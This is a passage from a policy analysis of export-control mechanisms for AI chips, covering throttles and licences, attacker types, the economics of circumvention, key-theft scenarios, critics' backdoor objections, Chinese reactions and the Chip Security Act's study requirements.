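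An owner also needs a way to appeal. Offline licensing makes this fairly simple, because a regulator that accepts the owner's explanation can issue a temporary licence. A front company could appeal too, so the regulator should require more than an email, such as a signed report from the chip or an inspection. The regulator would also need a deadline for its decision, because a company's chips could stand idle for months during an appeal. No appeal can restore a permanently damaged chip, which is a good reason not to use such damage as the response to a late reply or missing licence.

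Slowing a chip gradually limits the harm while an appeal continues, but it helps much less in a training run, where one slow chip slows the others. The mechanism should therefore warn the operator before it acts and identify the affected chip so that the operator can replace it.

These concessions also give smugglers some extra use, but the final speed matters more than the warning period. Suppose a chip runs normally for 14 days after a trigger, at half speed for another 14 and then at 20 per cent. Over a year it would do about 88 days' worth of full-speed work, including 67 days' worth at the final speed. Cutting it to half speed immediately, instead of after the 14-day warning, would reduce the total by only seven days' worth, while lowering the final speed to 5 per cent would reduce it by about 51. If a lawful owner's chip was triggered by mistake, the two-week warning could prevent any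 loss, provided the regulator corrected the mistake in time.

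## How much protection is enough against a determined owner

Export controls are harder to protect than most computer systems because the chip's owner may be the attacker. O'Gara and colleagues note that chip security has mostly been designed to keep users' secrets safe.

The owner of a smuggled chip has no deadline, can ruin spare chips while learning how to defeat the protection, and can refuse any update that would repair a flaw. A government that wants the chip to work may lend laboratories and staff. Attackers' equipment also improves after the chip leaves the factory. O'Gara and colleagues report that instruments for examining and altering chips are getting cheaper, although newer chips are harder to work on because they have smaller features and more layers.

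Apple's iPhone is the usual example of protection that works on a device the customer owns. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) calls the phone's security module highly reliable. Rohlf (2024), who is sceptical of building export controls into chips, accepts that the module has largely resisted attack, but expects attackers to invest far more in unlocking AI chips than people have spent on unlocking phones.

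### Four kinds of owner

O'Gara and colleagues classify attackers on a scale from CNAS that is based mainly on how much they fear discovery. "Minimally adversarial" attackers spend little and are very anxious not to get caught. "Covertly adversarial" attackers will spend heavily but still want to stay hidden. "Openly adversarial" attackers will spend very heavily and don't mind being discovered. Ansari classifies attackers by their resources instead, separating commercial actors, well-funded non-state groups and states.

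Together, the two approaches suggest four kinds of owner who might hold a diverted chip:

| Owner | Resources | Fear of discovery | Protection that researchers favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller | Little engineering skill | High where US law can reach | Signed firmware and secure boot |
| Commercial data centre | Its own engineers, but few it can trust with a secret | High if it wants to buy more chips | The same, plus tamper evidence and inspections |
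| Specialist laboratory | Skilled staff and equipment for physical attacks | Depends on the country | Tamper resistance that makes an attack cost more than compliance |
| State | Thousands of experts and the best laboratories | Low once it breaks the rules openly | Disputed |

An owner who tampers with the chips in a data centre has to keep it secret, which helps the defender. Petrie and Aarne expect that a company cheating its own government would tell only a few trusted employees, for fear of whistleblowers. But they also point to Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped make the technical changes used to cheat emissions tests.

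Petrie assumes the specialist laboratory is a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion, and proposes the thousands of embedded off-switches as a defence. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per switch would leave room for protection against signals that accidentally reveal secrets, because such protection has taken up considerable space in smartcards and payment terminals. The extra area seems manageable, since 10,000 switches would use 2.5 per cent of an H100's transistors even if each switch needed five times as many. The extra design work and power use might matter more.

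Researchers disagree most about how well protection would hold against a state. Ansari argues that even a state could not afford to alter thousands of chips one by one, and that its more dangerous option is to plant a weakness in a whole production run during design or manufacture. On this view, protection against a state only needs to make an attack leave evidence. Petrie and Aarne are less confident, and describe a state that openly breaks an agreement, assigns thousands of experts to look for flaws and then sets up a systematic way to disable the protection on many chips. Rohlf thinks that a state with plenty of devices to practise on can usually overcome physical protections. Ansari gives no cost figures for altering thousands of chips, so the claim that states could not afford it is a judgement.

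Two proposals for international agreements rely on guarded buildings as well as, or more than, protections on the chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) would keep every covered chip in a monitored facility, with inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network use alongside any mechanism on the chip. If inspectors could not establish what a machine was doing, its operators would have to switch it off. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, requires guards, access controls and inspection as a precondition, and does not rely on seals or hardware keys alone. Like tamper evidence, both approaches depend on the state admitting inspectors, so they offer little against chips that smugglers have already delivered.

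The four kinds of owner can also help one another. A reseller without a laboratory can hire one, or buy a method from someone who has already found it. A protection that resellers can't break on their own may therefore still fail if a laboratory can turn its method into a product.

### Defeating one chip or ten thousand

The importance of one successful attack depends on the attacker's goal. Petrie and Aarne point out that someone stealing a secret AI model may need to compromise only one device, while someone evading a licensing scheme may need to modify thousands or millions. Petrie therefore aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, a threshold far above the single smuggled GPU that a laboratory might unlock after a year's work.

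**At-scale circumvention** means defeating a protection cheaply enough to do it on thousands of chips. According to Petrie and Aarne, whether a physical attack can reach that scale depends on how often it succeeds, whether enough equipment is available, and how much time and money each chip takes.

Work on one chip can sometimes unlock the rest. A mistake in the firmware may be present in every chip that runs it, so an attacker has to find it only once. A secret that all the chips share has the same weakness. For example, Petrie and Aarne describe an enclosure that destroys a chip's key when opened, leaving the firmware unreadable. An attacker with one readable copy of that firmware could unlock every device, and one dishonest employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

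Designers have to limit what an attacker who breaks one chip can reuse on others, for example by giving each chip its own key. Petrie's main design goes further by storing no secret on the chip, so an attacker would have to alter the circuits or steal the issuer's signing key. To guard against theft, Petrie recommends requiring several independent parties to approve each use of that key.

### When would an attack pay for itself?

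A simple calculation shows why the cost per chip matters so much. The figures below are assumptions, not estimates for any product:

- A laboratory spends *F* = $10 million, once, to find a way to remove a throttle.
- Applying the method costs *c* = $500 per chip.
- A chip is worth $25,000 at full speed and $5,000 when throttled, so removing the throttle restores *v* = $20,000.

The laboratory gains *v* − *c*, or $19,500, on each chip. It recovers its investment after

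*F* / (*v* − *c*) = 10,000,000 / 19,500 ≈ 513 chips

That is a small number for chip smuggling. Prosecutors and journalists often describe cases involving thousands of chips, and CNAS cites one reported case of 2,400. With that many chips, the laboratory would make a profit of almost $37 million.

Raising the one-off cost of finding a method delays the profit but may not prevent it. If finding the method took Petrie's entire $1 billion, the project would pay for itself after about 51,300 chips. Epoch AI's central estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s have been smuggled into China, so a market of that size could cover the project's cost if the same method worked on most of the chips.

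**Keys unique to each chip** raise *c* instead. If extracting each key cost the laboratory $10,000, it would need to unlock 1,000 chips to break even. At $19,000 per chip it would need 10,000, and at $20,000 or more it would never recover its investment. Time could be an even tighter limit. If each chip took a full day on a specialist workbench, unlocking 10,000 in a year would require 28 workbenches running every day. But unique keys help only if the attacker has to extract them, so they don't protect against a firmware flaw that lets the chip skip the check.

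**Destructive failure** adds the risk of losing the chip. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *u* = $5,000 the value of the throttled chip, which a failed attempt destroys. The average gain from each attempt is

*s* × *v* − (1 − *s*) × *u* − *c*

If half the attempts fail, the average profit per attempt is $7,000, and the laboratory needs 1,429 attempts to break even. If fewer than 22 per cent succeed, it loses money on the average attempt.

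The threat that tampering will destroy a chip deters its owner much less if an off-switch has already disabled the chip. If a disabled chip is worth nothing and a working one $25,000, a $500 attempt to restore it is worthwhile with any chance of success above 2 per cent. A throttled chip still has some value, which the owner would risk losing by tampering with it.

**Inspections** help deter owners who can be penalised. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a method that avoids sending inspectors abroad. Officials would choose chips at random by serial number and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy or similar office. Staff there would need training to recognise replicas and swapped serial numbers. The disruption should be modest. In a study they cite of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs, about 0.45 per cent needed replacing each year, so requesting one chip in 1,000 a year would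 add less than a quarter to the work of replacing chips. Sending chips in would be more awkward if a sealed enclosure covered a whole server.

Suppose an approved data centre removes the throttle from *n* chips before selling them to China, and officials ask for each of its chips with a probability of one in 1,000. The chance that they ask for at least one of the missing chips is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. Aarne and Petrie use the same formula for testing newly made devices, where 1,000 compromised devices would have a 63 per cent chance of discovery. If getting caught costs the data centre $50 million, its break-even point rises from 513 chips to about 2,940. Such a penalty could deter a company with a large legitimate business, but it would have no effect on a front company that planned to close after the sale, or on the buyer in China.

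| Change to the example | Break-even point |
|---|---|
| None | 513 chips |
| One-off cost of $1 billion | About 51,300 chips |
| $10,000 of work per chip | 1,000 chips |
| $19,000 of work per chip | 10,000 chips |
| Half of attempts destroy the chip | 1,429 attempts |
| Random requests and a $50 million penalty | About 2,940 chips |

The calculation also leaves out depreciation. If the chip's restored value fell by half while the laboratory was working, the original example would require 1,053 chips instead of 513. A state might disregard the calculation, because it may value the computing power far above the chips' market price.

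The Chip Security Act would have the government estimate what circumvention would cost. The estimate would be of little use unless it separated the one-off cost from the cost per chip.

### How existing hardware has fared

The closest commercial technology is confidential computing, which protects a program and its data from whoever runs the machine. Cloud customers use it so they do not have to fully trust the cloud company. Nvidia's H100 includes a version, and several proposals for location checks and licences would build on it.

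Nvidia did not design the H100's security features to withstand a hostile owner with a laboratory. Ansari quotes a RAND report which found that these features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". In December 2024, CNAS similarly concluded that the H100 could not resist some attackers, including foreign holders of smuggled chips and dishonest data-centre staff. Ansari also cites the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that includes major chipmakers, as saying that confidential-computing products generally do not cover sophisticated physical attacks. In a notice about its older 7-Series chips, which are not confidential-computing products, AMD also acknowledges limits to their protection against attackers who can reach the back of the die.

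The wider record is mixed:

- Researchers have repeatedly found serious weaknesses in Intel's SGX, an early form of confidential computing for ordinary processors.
- Systematic testing has also found flaws in systems built on TrustZone, a comparable technology for chips in phones and other small devices.
- Researchers broke an older IBM security module and extracted a key from it.
- When Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025, nobody had publicly broken the four devices then on sale with the highest FIPS 140 rating, made by IBM and Private Machines.

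The SGX and TrustZone results show the risks of complexity more than those of physical access, since many such weaknesses can be exploited without a laboratory. The rated modules show that much stronger protection is possible in a small, specialised device. But Petrie and Aarne note that the modules' makers publish little about how the protection works, and that outsiders don't know how well it would withstand an attack by a state. Successful attacks may also be secret, since a laboratory that broke a module for a government would have no reason to announce it.

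A government cannot treat the H100's existing features as adequate protection for a throttle, because they failed against an attack that their maker did not design them to resist. A defence built to resist that attack might still succeed. Competition may not improve the existing features. Aarne and Petrie argue that chipmakers cut back on security testing to release products quickly, and that customers are poorly equipped to judge how secure the chips are.

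### Is imperfect protection worth having?

CNAS argues that an enclosure can deter attackers without being tamper-proof if tampering is expensive or might destroy the chip. Avellar and Grunewald argue similarly that location checks and inspections can be useful even if determined smugglers sometimes evade them, because evasion costs money. Petrie and Aarne consider a system secure enough when circumventing it costs more than it is worth to most actors in most circumstances.

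Rohlf judges these mechanisms much less favourably, concluding that one must be nearly perfect to have lasting value because attackers will eventually find any flaw and owners will not install the fix. If every chip in a generation has the same programming mistake, attackers can easily repeat the exploit, and the mechanism fails across the generation. Rohlf adds that every chip above the export threshold needs the mechanism, since buyers will otherwise choose those without it.

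These arguments are more compatible than they look. Rohlf accepts that defeating the mechanism could cost far more if attackers had to extract a unique key from each chip with custom equipment, and wants the total cost to rise at least in proportion to the number of chips. CNAS's argument is strongest under those conditions. Rohlf and CNAS disagree mainly about whether a manufacturer can build a complex chip without leaving attackers a cheaper way to defeat the mechanism.

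Attackers would also need time to find a reusable flaw, and that delay has some value. If they needed 14 months, about as long as miners took to fully unlock some of Nvidia's limited gaming cards, a chip with a five-year working life would be throttled for nearly a quarter of it. Those would be its most valuable months. The manufacturer could also fix the flaw in later chips. But buyers who expected attackers to find a flaw could stockpile throttled chips at a discount and wait.

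### Tests that could settle the question

For a test to be informative, independent teams would need finished chips, permission to destroy some of them, and about as much time and money as a serious attacker would have. They should also get the design documents and source code, because Rohlf expects states to try to steal these.

After the first success, the teams should repeat the attack on fresh chips from several batches and record the cost of each attempt, the time it takes and the number of chips they ruin. If the tenth chip costs almost as much to unlock as the first, the protection limits smuggling in the way CNAS expects. If a less skilled team can unlock the tenth in minutes by following instructions, Rohlf is right about that generation of chips.

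Even a small trial could test the destructive-failure example. If a team tried its best method on 13 chips and failed every time, the organisers could be 95 per cent confident that the method's success rate was below the 22 per cent needed to make a profit. The result would apply only to that method and that team. Another team might find a different flaw, so testing can reveal a reusable weakness but not rule one out.

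CNAS recommends a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of today's AI chips, along with government programmes in which experts attack new designs. Aarne and Petrie propose giving security researchers randomly chosen devices to test. A prize would have to compete with the black market. In the original example, a method that worked on 10,000 chips would earn its owner $185 million after costs, far more than a typical reward for reporting a flaw. Prizes would attract honest researchers but would probably not persuade a smuggler's laboratory to disclose its discovery.

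O'Gara and colleagues say that existing tamper protections have not been extensively tested on high-performance AI chips, and that such tests may be difficult without the chip designers' help. They suggest starting with reconfigurable chips, which outside researchers can program. Tests on these chips could reveal mistakes in a licensing circuit, but not how much it would cost to open a finished accelerator and keep it working.

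## Whether these features would create new security weaknesses

If a smuggler cannot remove a throttle, neither can a hospital or an army when somebody else gains control of it. Critics of the Chip Security Act have built their main argument on this. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a Washington nonprofit, made the argument against the original bill, and Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* made a broader version in August 2025. Together, their case runs roughly as follows:

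1. A throttle needs privileged control over the chip, meaning a power to override the owner.
2. Someone can steal that control, find a flaw in it or misuse it.
3. American and allied users run the same chip designs as the buyers whom the rules target.
4. A throttle would therefore endanger the people it is supposed to protect.

The Center warns that attackers could disable every American-made chip, and Nvidia calls such controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". All three premises are at least partly true. But AI chips already contain controls that an attacker could abuse, so it is harder to say how much danger a throttle would add.

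### The control that chipmakers already have

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs already accept signed firmware from Nvidia. Someone who stole the signing key and got malicious firmware onto customers' machines could slow or stop the chips, or perhaps spy on the customers' work. Customers tolerate this risk because they need a way to receive firmware fixes.

A throttle could have much less power than firmware. Ma and Forzani's circuits respond to a signal that sets how far to slow the chip, and an attacker who controlled only that signal could not read a customer's data or change a program. The bigger worry is the code that decides whether an order is genuine. It has to read files from outside, and a programming mistake could let an attacker use a malicious file to take over the processor that runs the code. A small fixed circuit that only checks signatures, like the one in Petrie's embedded off-switches,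 would be safer because reviewers could examine all of it.

The comparison with firmware is less reassuring because a large operator can test new firmware on a few machines and reject it if it causes problems, whereas a throttle is useful only if the owner cannot reject it. CNAS's plan for a security module would also stop chips with outdated firmware from running, so owners would have less time to test an update before they had to install it. If a government agency issued the licences, attackers could target that agency as well as the manufacturer.

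### Secret backdoors and announced controls

A **backdoor** is a means of access or control that bypasses the owner's normal security, usually without the owner's knowledge. Nvidia argues that no secret backdoor can be a good one, but a throttle required by a public law would not be secret. Buyers would know about it before buying, and researchers could look for flaws if the manufacturer published the design.

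Nvidia also objects to controls that work without the owner's consent, and disclosing them would not resolve that objection. In its statement, Nvidia accepts phone features such as remote wipe because the user controls them, but compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. No export throttle could meet this standard, because a smuggler would turn off an optional one. The disagreement is partly about who should have authority over a chip after its sale, and better engineering cannot settle that question.

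Nvidia has itself sold gaming cards with a disclosed limiter that slowed cryptocurrency mining whether or not the buyer agreed. The limiter had no remote trigger, so a hacker could not have used it to slow everyone's cards at once. Nvidia's security argument is much stronger against controls that someone can operate after the sale.

Both critics cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls and data while letting the government decrypt them. Each message carried a "Law Enforcement Access Field" that helped investigators recover the key. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep the encryption while preventing investigators from recovering the key. The field was validated only by a 16-bit checksum, so a user could generate false fields until one passed, after about 65,000 attempts on average. The Center wrongly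 describes this flaw as allowing unauthorised access through the backdoor.

Clipper is therefore better evidence that owners can defeat a government control than that hackers can take one over. It still supports the critics, because the design was flawed even though the government had openly announced its access, and because buyers avoided the chip. According to the Center, only one commercial phone ever included it.

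### Splitting the key

Nvidia says that kill switches create single points of failure. One remedy is to divide the signing key among several organisations, so that a thief who steals one share cannot sign anything. Suppose five organisations hold a share each and any three can sign together. If each share has a 1 per cent chance of being stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance of at least three being stolen that year is about 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 100 for a key kept in one place.

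The thefts might not be independent, because all five organisations could use the same faulty software. An attacker could also trick three of the holders into approving a malicious order, without stealing any shares. Clipper's designers had divided each chip's key between two government agencies, but Blaze's attack needed neither half.

Splitting a key also makes it easier to block a signature. If *k* of *n* holders have to sign, *k* dishonest holders can forge an approval, while *n* − *k* + 1 can prevent one by refusing or by losing their shares. If three of five have to sign, three holders can do either. Requiring all five would make forgery much harder but would let any one holder block every signature. That is tolerable if the signature orders a throttle, but if it renews a licence, lawful chips stop when it fails to arrive.

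Shares held only by American agencies would not protect a Japanese buyer from a decision by the US government. Aarne and Petrie warn of a similar problem in international agreements, where one bloc could use deliberate flaws in a licence mechanism to restrict another's chips unexpectedly. They suggest that rival blocs design the mechanism together and justify every choice to one another. They support this suggestion by pointing to long-standing suspicions that the National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.

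One proposal for countries that cannot work together is to use two security processors, one from each bloc, which would lock the device if their outputs disagreed. This might raise the overhead from, say, 5 to 10 per cent. The design would stop either bloc from secretly approving something, but a bloc could still disable the device by making its own processor give a wrong answer. Washington is also unlikely to give China a vote on licences meant to keep chips out of China. It could more plausibly give a vote to allied governments, whose companies would then have some protection against an American decision to cut them off.

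### Checking licences without remote access

An offline licence needs no remote connection, so a hacker elsewhere has no open channel for sending the chip commands. This is probably the strongest reply to the critics' second premise, since much of their argument concerns remote attacks.

The licence file is still input from outside, so a flaw in the checking code would remain dangerous. AI tools have made such flaws much easier to find. Attackers exploit only a small share of recorded vulnerabilities, but a flaw that could disable thousands of expensive chips would attract more interest than most.

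Defenders can use the same tools before a chip goes into production. They have to find mistakes in fixed circuits by then, because updates can't change those circuits. The Center adds that older chips could keep their weaknesses after the government updates its rules, leaving security teams with more old equipment to protect.

Nobody can yet measure these risks from experience. Ma and Forzani cite a review which found that most enforcement mechanisms are still policy proposals rather than designs engineers could build. Predictions about how often attackers would break them therefore rest on comparisons with other products.

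### Keeping the requirement to exports

The Center's third premise is that users in the United States and allied countries would get the same chips. The Center warns that lives could be at risk if someone disabled chips in health care or critical infrastructure and the surrounding systems had no proper backup. Nvidia lists CT scanners, air-traffic radar tracking and game consoles among the uses of its GPUs.

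Most of the machines on Nvidia's list would probably not have a throttle. CSIS reports that the Act's supporters want it to cover only data-centre GPUs, and that the draft excludes consumer hardware and edge devices, which process data locally. But a hospital can depend on a cloud service that runs on covered chips, so excluding its scanners does not remove the risk entirely.

The Act's requirement applies to chips that leave the country, so a manufacturer could try to keep the throttle out of domestic ones. It could do this in three main ways:

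- **A separate design** would give domestic users the cleanest protection. But it would add to the already high cost of designing a chip, and every later improvement would need testing on both versions.
- **Export-only firmware** would be much cheaper. However, the export version would carry a genuine signature, so an attacker might install it on a domestic chip. The domestic chip would need some permanent way to reject it.
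- **A one-time fuse** could disable the throttle for good in chips meant for domestic buyers. Users would have to trust that the fuse really did this, and that no flaw let an attacker bypass it.

All three leave unthrottled chips on the American market, where smugglers can buy them. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identified at least two Nvidia customers in California with Chinese owners. Their ownership is not evidence of smuggling, but it shows that a buyer's address does not reliably indicate who controls the chips. Rohlf's warning that buyers will seek out chips without the mechanism applies here too.

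If the government closed this loophole by requiring throttles in domestic chips, the critics' third premise would become true for American users. Exempting domestic chips would still leave allied users exposed, because a chip sold to Japan or Britain is an export, as is one that an American company installs in its own data centre abroad. The reply that the requirement applies only to exports therefore does almost nothing to answer the Center's point about allied users.

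Nvidia already applies one requirement only to foreign customers. On 30 November 2026 it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its free monitoring tool. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool verifies the location and identity of customers' products and already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. When Nvidia presented the service in December 2025, it stressed that its location-tracking software contained no kill switch, according to Mujtaba in *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking*.

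Compulsory monitoring fits poorly with Nvidia's earlier praise for optional tools, but it does not contradict the company's position on kill switches. The tool cannot slow a chip, and a customer who refuses it loses access to future sales but can still use existing hardware. However, the tool does give attackers a different target, the chips' location data. The Center worries that a flaw in location verification could reveal where sensitive government and military chips are, and a central record of GPU locations could be valuable to a spy.

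Nvidia's objections do not seem to come from an inability to build location checks. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement the Act's tracking measures. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had publicly called the measures "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) says that Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm Foster's account. That account concerned tracking, not throttling.

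### The different risks of anti-tamper protection

Anti-tamper protection does not give anyone a way to command a chip, so most of the argument about stolen control does not apply to it. It is more likely to cause ordinary problems. A false alarm could delete data the chip needs to work, and an independent repair shop could not open a sealed board without setting off the alarm. A chip that destroys itself by mistake harms one owner, and spare parts can usually limit the damage.

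If malicious software could overheat a chip or disturb its voltage enough to set off the tamper sensors, an intruder could destroy many chips without touching them. Designers would have to make sure that nothing under software control could trigger a permanent response.

Anti-tamper protection also makes independent inspection harder. A customer who suspects a backdoor may want to open a few chips and compare their circuits with the published design. A tamper-responsive package would react as it would to a smuggler trying to remove a throttle, so it could prevent a lawful owner from checking what the throttle does.

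Aarne and Petrie propose that outside organisations test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000, and photograph the circuits of some of them in detail. The manufacturer would also give each customer devices from a random mixture of batches, so that a saboteur could not direct a compromised batch to a chosen victim. These checks would help a customer who trusted the testers. But physical defences are harder to verify than software, and they expect existing defences to be inadequate for high-stakes international use.

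Anti-tamper protection also benefits lawful owners by making their data and AI models harder to steal from the hardware. A throttle brings them little benefit, except perhaps by making the chips less attractive to thieves, and it would introduce a mechanism that could slow a whole fleet of computers at once.

### If someone stole the signing key

Suppose lawful owners in approved countries have a million exported chips. A government agency controls the throttle with one signing key, and the manufacturer signs firmware with a different one. If a thief copies the agency's key without anyone noticing, what the thief can do depends on whether that key signs permissions or orders.

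Under a licence scheme, chips need a licence signed with a secret key to run. Anyone who stole the key could sell forged licences to the holders of smuggled chips, which would then run without limit. This would wreck export enforcement, but most lawful owners would notice nothing, because they already have permission and their data centres would keep working.

In Petrie's minimal version, a chip accepts a licence only if its number is higher than any the chip has used before. A thief who also broke into a data centre's systems could give each chip a forged licence with a small allowance and the highest possible number. Once the chip had used up the allowance, it would reject every genuine licence, because none could have a higher number. Designers could prevent this by making the chip accept only the next number in sequence, or by tying each licence to a fresh random number, as Petrie's later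 design does.

The agency should keep signing with the stolen key while the manufacturer distributes firmware that contains a new public key. Rollback protection would then prevent anyone from returning an updated chip to the old firmware. Abandoning the stolen key at once would do more harm than the thief had done, because lawful chips would stop working when their licences expired. If each licence lasts 30 days and renewals are spread evenly, about 33,000 of the million lawful chips would stop each day, and a third would have stopped after ten days.

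The holders of smuggled chips would not install the update, so their chips would keep accepting forged licences for the rest of their working lives. Recovery would therefore protect only future enforcement. If the manufacturer had built the public key into the silicon, even lawful chips could not switch to a new one, and the agency would have to keep using the stolen key for them. Using different keys for different batches, as Petrie suggests, would limit the loss. With 20 equal batches, one stolen key would affect 5 per cent of the chips.

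Under a remote command scheme, chips run at full speed until they receive a signed order to slow down. Suppose the thief can reach 600,000 of the million lawful chips through the internet or through systems that pass on the agency's orders. An order to cut their speed by 80 per cent would remove computing power equal to that of 480,000 chips. Smuggled chips that their owners had disconnected would keep running at full speed.

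The agency could not fix this by sending an order to restore full speed, because the thief could immediately sign another order to slow down, and the chips could not tell the two senders apart. Owners would have to disconnect their machines, install firmware with a new public key by hand, and then deliver a restoration order signed with the new private key. This would work only if the throttled chip can still load firmware and the thief does not also have the manufacturer's key.

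If the order had instead damaged the chips permanently, for example by blowing fuses, a new key would not restore them. Replacing 600,000 chips at $25,000 each would cost $15 billion, and manufacturers could not produce that many quickly. A remotely triggered response should therefore be reversible. A two-week delay before an order takes effect would also give lawful owners time to disconnect their chips and question the order.

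A stolen key is only one of the things that could go wrong:

| Event | Licence scheme | Remote command scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Thief copies the agency's key | Smuggled chips run freely; most lawful chips are unaffected | Thief can slow any chip that an order can reach |
| Attack takes the agency offline | Lawful chips stop as their licences run out | Chips keep running |
| Agency turns against a lawful owner | Owner's chips eventually stop, even if disconnected | Owner can disconnect to avoid the order |

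A remote command scheme is hard to justify because a stolen key would put law-abiding owners with connected chips at serious risk, while smugglers could mostly avoid enforcement by going offline. A stolen key does much less damage under licensing, but every owner depends on the agency to renew their licence. An attacker could disable computers in bulk without stealing anything, by blocking renewals until the licences expired. Longer licences and emergency extensions would reduce that danger.

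The Center is therefore right that a throttle could create a way to disable chips in bulk. This is true of both schemes, although the Center does not distinguish between them. Its warning that attackers could make all American-made chips useless is overstated, because attackers could not affect chips that lack the mechanism, and lawful owners could recover from many attacks if the designers had planned for them.

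### China's summons of Nvidia

China raised fears of American control over exported chips before any law required the chips to have a tracking device or throttle. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over concerns that someone could track its H20 chip and turn it off remotely (Fortune, 2025). The Trump administration had reversed its restriction on selling the H20 to China only weeks earlier.

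In a statement quoted by TRT World, the regulator mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature. The regulator asked for an explanation and supporting documents, but did not describe any flaw it had found in the H20 itself.

Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. Nvidia published its longer statement against kill switches the following week, so it was addressing worried customers as well as American lawmakers.

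The episode shows that a proposal can damage trust before anyone builds the feature, but it is weak evidence that the H20 contained a backdoor. China's government had other reasons to discourage the use of American chips. CSIS notes that Beijing has used US export controls to justify large investments in Chinese chip companies such as Biren and Moore Threads, and expects Beijing to portray even limited tracking as American overreach. A safer design might therefore do little to change Beijing's public position.

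Later Chinese reactions have focused less on backdoors. In July 2026, when senators were preparing to add the Chip Security Act and two related bills to the annual defence bill, Chinese embassy spokesperson Liu Chang condemned "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains. The remarks, as quoted in Chow (2026), *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, concern trade and the treatment of Chinese companies and do not mention hidden controls. When Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some foreign customers, *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, said the tool was neither a built-in GPS tracker nor a remote shutdown system.

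### Have buyers turned to other suppliers?

The Chinese government banned imports of Nvidia's H20, and Parameter, a financial news site, reported that officials blocked Chinese technology companies from buying Nvidia hardware after national security reviews. Beijing also wants to build up its own chip industry, so these measures do not show how much the fear of backdoors mattered.

Warnings about backdoors evidently did not end Chinese companies' demand for Nvidia's chips. *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (Ferreira, 2026) described continuing sales to China despite the US restrictions. Huang told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were still moving computers with Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). But these buyers were getting chips without an export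 throttle, so their purchases do not show that they would accept one.

There is less evidence from other countries. CSIS warns that buyers in Asia, the Middle East and Europe may look for suppliers they consider more neutral, and suggests that companies in countries such as France, Germany and Israel could benefit. It does not name a buyer that has changed AI-chip suppliers for this reason. Its closest example is the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or decided against. One reason was concern about American control through the aircraft's software, but rising costs and a wish for greater independence also contributed.

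The Center also expects extra components, higher power use and slower processing to make American chips less attractive. This seems unlikely for the throttling circuits alone, since those in Ma and Forzani's design would take up very little of the chip. Buyers would probably care much more about who could activate the circuits.

International Computer Concepts, an American server company with customers in Malaysia, seems willing to accept monitoring. Its head of global sales, Richard Rudometkin, told Martin that the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval for GPUs. His main worry was that the new export rules would delay honest buyers. This is one seller's view of a monitoring tool, and customers might react differently to a device that could slow their computers.

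Buyers also have few good alternatives now, because Chinese factories cannot make enough advanced chips even for their own market. A foreign company that dislikes American controls may still buy American chips in 2027 but start planning to replace them. Sales figures would not show that loss of trust until another supplier could offer comparable chips in large numbers.

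## Why Congress ordered studies instead of requirements

Successive versions of the Chip Security Act have let the Commerce Department decide whether a throttle is worth its risks. Between May 2025 and June 2026, the drafts became less favourable to throttling in what the department would have to study, how long it could take and whether it would have to act on the results.

Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist who has designed computer chips, planned a stronger bill before he cosponsored the Act. Reuters reported in May 2025 that his bill would have regulators write rules for tracking exported chips and would stop chips from starting up without a proper licence. The Act required tracking but left anything like this off-switch to a study.

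### The original bill

Cotton's U.S. Senate bill of 8 May 2025 gave Commerce 180 days after enactment to require location verification on every covered chip before export. It set the same deadline for requiring exporters to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or had been tampered with.

The bill also gave Commerce one year to assess, together with the Defense Department, what else to add. The assessment had to examine how feasible, reliable and effective these methods would be:

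- preventing people from tampering with, disabling or manipulating covered chips;
- workload verification, which means checking what kind of computing a chip is doing, such as whether it is training a large model;
- modifying the functionality of illicitly acquired chips, which could mean a throttle or an off-switch;
- any other method that Commerce thought appropriate for preventing unauthorised use.

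For each method, the department had to analyse:

- the cost, including any loss of performance and any new vulnerabilities;
- the benefits, including better compliance with export law and more success in detecting or preventing unauthorised use;
- how easily someone could disable or manipulate the method itself;
- what it would cost to circumvent the method at scale.

Commerce had to report the results to Congress within the same year. If it judged a mechanism appropriate, it had to require that mechanism on exported chips within two years of finishing the assessment. So a throttle could have become mandatory within three years of enactment without another vote in Congress.

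### How the later drafts changed

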